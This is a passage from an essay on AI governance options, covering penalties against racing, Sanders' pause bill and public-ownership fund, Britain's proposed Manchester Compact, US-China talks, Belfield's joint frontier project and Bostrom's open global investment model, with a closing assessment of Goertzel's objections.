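A reliable penalty changes the result. If a company loses 2 points for racing, one that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, and two that both race get nothing. Slowing down is then the better choice whatever the other company does. The signatories wanted a government's help with this because companies can't easily inspect or punish one another. The penalty works only if someone can detect the racing, which becomes harder as the computing power needed for a frontier model falls.

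Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September AI leaders were openly asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain them. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further that month, announcing a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Under the bill, the US government would work with other countries to extend the ban worldwide. Sanders hadn't yet released the full text, and it was unclear how much support the bill would get. The White House accord relies on promises rather than penalties.

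Britain has proposed an international version. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI, and that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
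- independent experts check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

None of these measures would limit the pace of AI development, but the Compact could make a later slowdown easier because inspectors and incident reports would help governments see when they needed one. The case for caution has support from Britain's AI Security Institute, which told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But Britain plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it will be asking other countries to accept safeguards that it hasn't yet put into a dedicated law.

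The plan needs the United States and China, as Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, but Washington has been moving away from it. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that American officials would press the G20 not to create new AI oversight bodies. On 19 November, President Trump rejected global regulation while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

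The two governments have been more flexible in private. In September they held talks that Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls their first AI dialogue. In November Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. These steps show that the rivals can talk about AI and agree on a principle, but inspecting each other's data centres would be far more intrusive.

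A crisis might change what governments will accept. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious. The July attack on Hugging Face was a small test of this idea. It shook Sam Altman enough that he said the industry might have to pace itself, but it didn't produce a binding international rule. Waiting for a larger crisis is also a poor plan if the first large one could do irreversible damage.

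### Public ownership

Sanders has also proposed that the public own half of the leading AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions, and eventually pay money to Americans. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, compares this with Alaska's fund, which has paid residents yearly dividends from oil for about fifty years.

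The Trump administration already held stakes in about 20 private businesses by June 2026, according to an estimate by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Cato objects to the Sanders plan because Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already owned, whereas the plan would take shares from private companies. It also thinks a government that owns half a company will find it hard to regulate that company fairly.

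Nathan Sanders, a data scientist with no connection to the senator's campaign, and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's aims but make a similar objection from the left. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that a fund whose value depends on AI companies would have an incentive to favour their growth, even at the expense of workers or competitors. They point out that Norway's investments in oil companies don't seem to have made those companies greener.

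Sanders and Schneier treat profits and control as separate problems. They would share the profits through taxes, such as Senator Warren's proposed levy on data centres' energy use. For control, they want a "public option", meaning publicly built models that private ones must match or beat to win customers. Switzerland already has one, Apertus, which researchers at Swiss universities built on public supercomputers. Apertus is strong on transparency and copyright but, by Sanders and Schneier's own account, doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. A public option that few customers would choose puts little pressure on private companies, and a better one would need far more computing power.

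The senator's plan is still a proposal. It would bring companies closer to the state, so Goertzel could reasonably count it as a version of the state-aligned path. The danger would depend on who casts the fund's votes. If the president appointed its directors, the fund would give more power to someone who already commands the army. An independent board or a direct vote by citizens would spread that control more widely. A public option is harder for Goertzel to classify, because a state would own the model without controlling the private companies or shutting out open developers.

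### A joint project

Governments could also build frontier AI together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs at secure shared sites. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, and later absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less threatening to others than one run by a single country or company.

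Access to chips would give countries a reason to join. An international agency would check that each country properly regulated frontier AI, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is practical because many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each sensitive good in the nuclear trade has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

His plan depends on frontier AI needing enormous compute, and he accepts that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread across many sites removed that need. Some of this has already happened. He cites 10^26 operations as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. A lower threshold would cover them, but inspectors would then have many more developers to watch.

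The nearest existing arrangement is much more modest. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. They could build on this agreement to set up shared chip controls, but they aren't training a model together. A project that excluded China might also leave two hostile blocs, which is close to what Goertzel expects anyway.

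### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) starts from existing companies and proposes that one or more of them develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy their shares. The host country would regulate safety but promise not to seize the companies. Rival powers would share in the profits and have some say, so they would have less reason to race or attack.

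Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare this with an American government project. The coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The United States has 4.2% of the world's people, so if Americans shared the project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for global share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal but still extreme.

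That comparison is more accurate for profits than for control in Bostrom's model. To separate the two, he suggests several kinds of shares. In his illustrative figures, some carry one vote each and others 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares, all of the 1,000-vote kind, and the public held the rest with one vote each, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom would prefer voting power to be widely spread, but his model doesn't guarantee it.

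He takes the danger of seizure seriously and suggests placing data centres in several countries. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys needed to keep the American ones running. If nine countries held keys and at least four had to send regular approval, any six could shut the data centres down by withholding theirs, but five could not. A president who took over a company would then risk losing the use of its data centres. But it is hard to imagine the Pentagon relying on a system that six foreign governments could switch off.

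Bostrom grants several other objections. China might invest and still build its own AGI, especially if it feared that the US government would block exports. People in poor countries would have very little influence. If AI improved very quickly, ordinary regulation would be too slow, so the company might need government representatives inside it or even a formal partnership with the state. His model would then begin to resemble the state-aligned path, though with foreign shareholders who had reason to resist a full government takeover.

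He wrote in June 2025 that the situation already roughly matched his model, since investors in many countries could buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and major chip companies. Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public bring the situation somewhat closer to the model. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic are evidence against a close match, because they suggest that an American AI company can't rely on the government to respect its independence. No government has adopted the model as policy.

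### How far Goertzel's reply reaches

Goertzel replies to hopes for a better arrangement that a democratic world government isn't available. This objection counts against a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence. It also applies to the most ambitious form of Belfield's plan, in which every major power eventually gives up its separate projects.

Most of the other proposals don't require a world government. Congress could create Sanders's fund, and Switzerland built Apertus without asking anyone's permission. Bostrom relies on existing property law because he doubts that states could set up a new global institution in time. The leading developers could slow down without a world government, and the Manchester Compact would be an agreement between states that otherwise remain rivals.

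For these proposals, Goertzel needs a different argument, one about what particular governments will do in the next few years. He has good evidence about the Compact, since the current American administration opposes new oversight bodies. But one government's policy can change much faster than the structure of world politics. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, the year Goertzel expects human-level AI.
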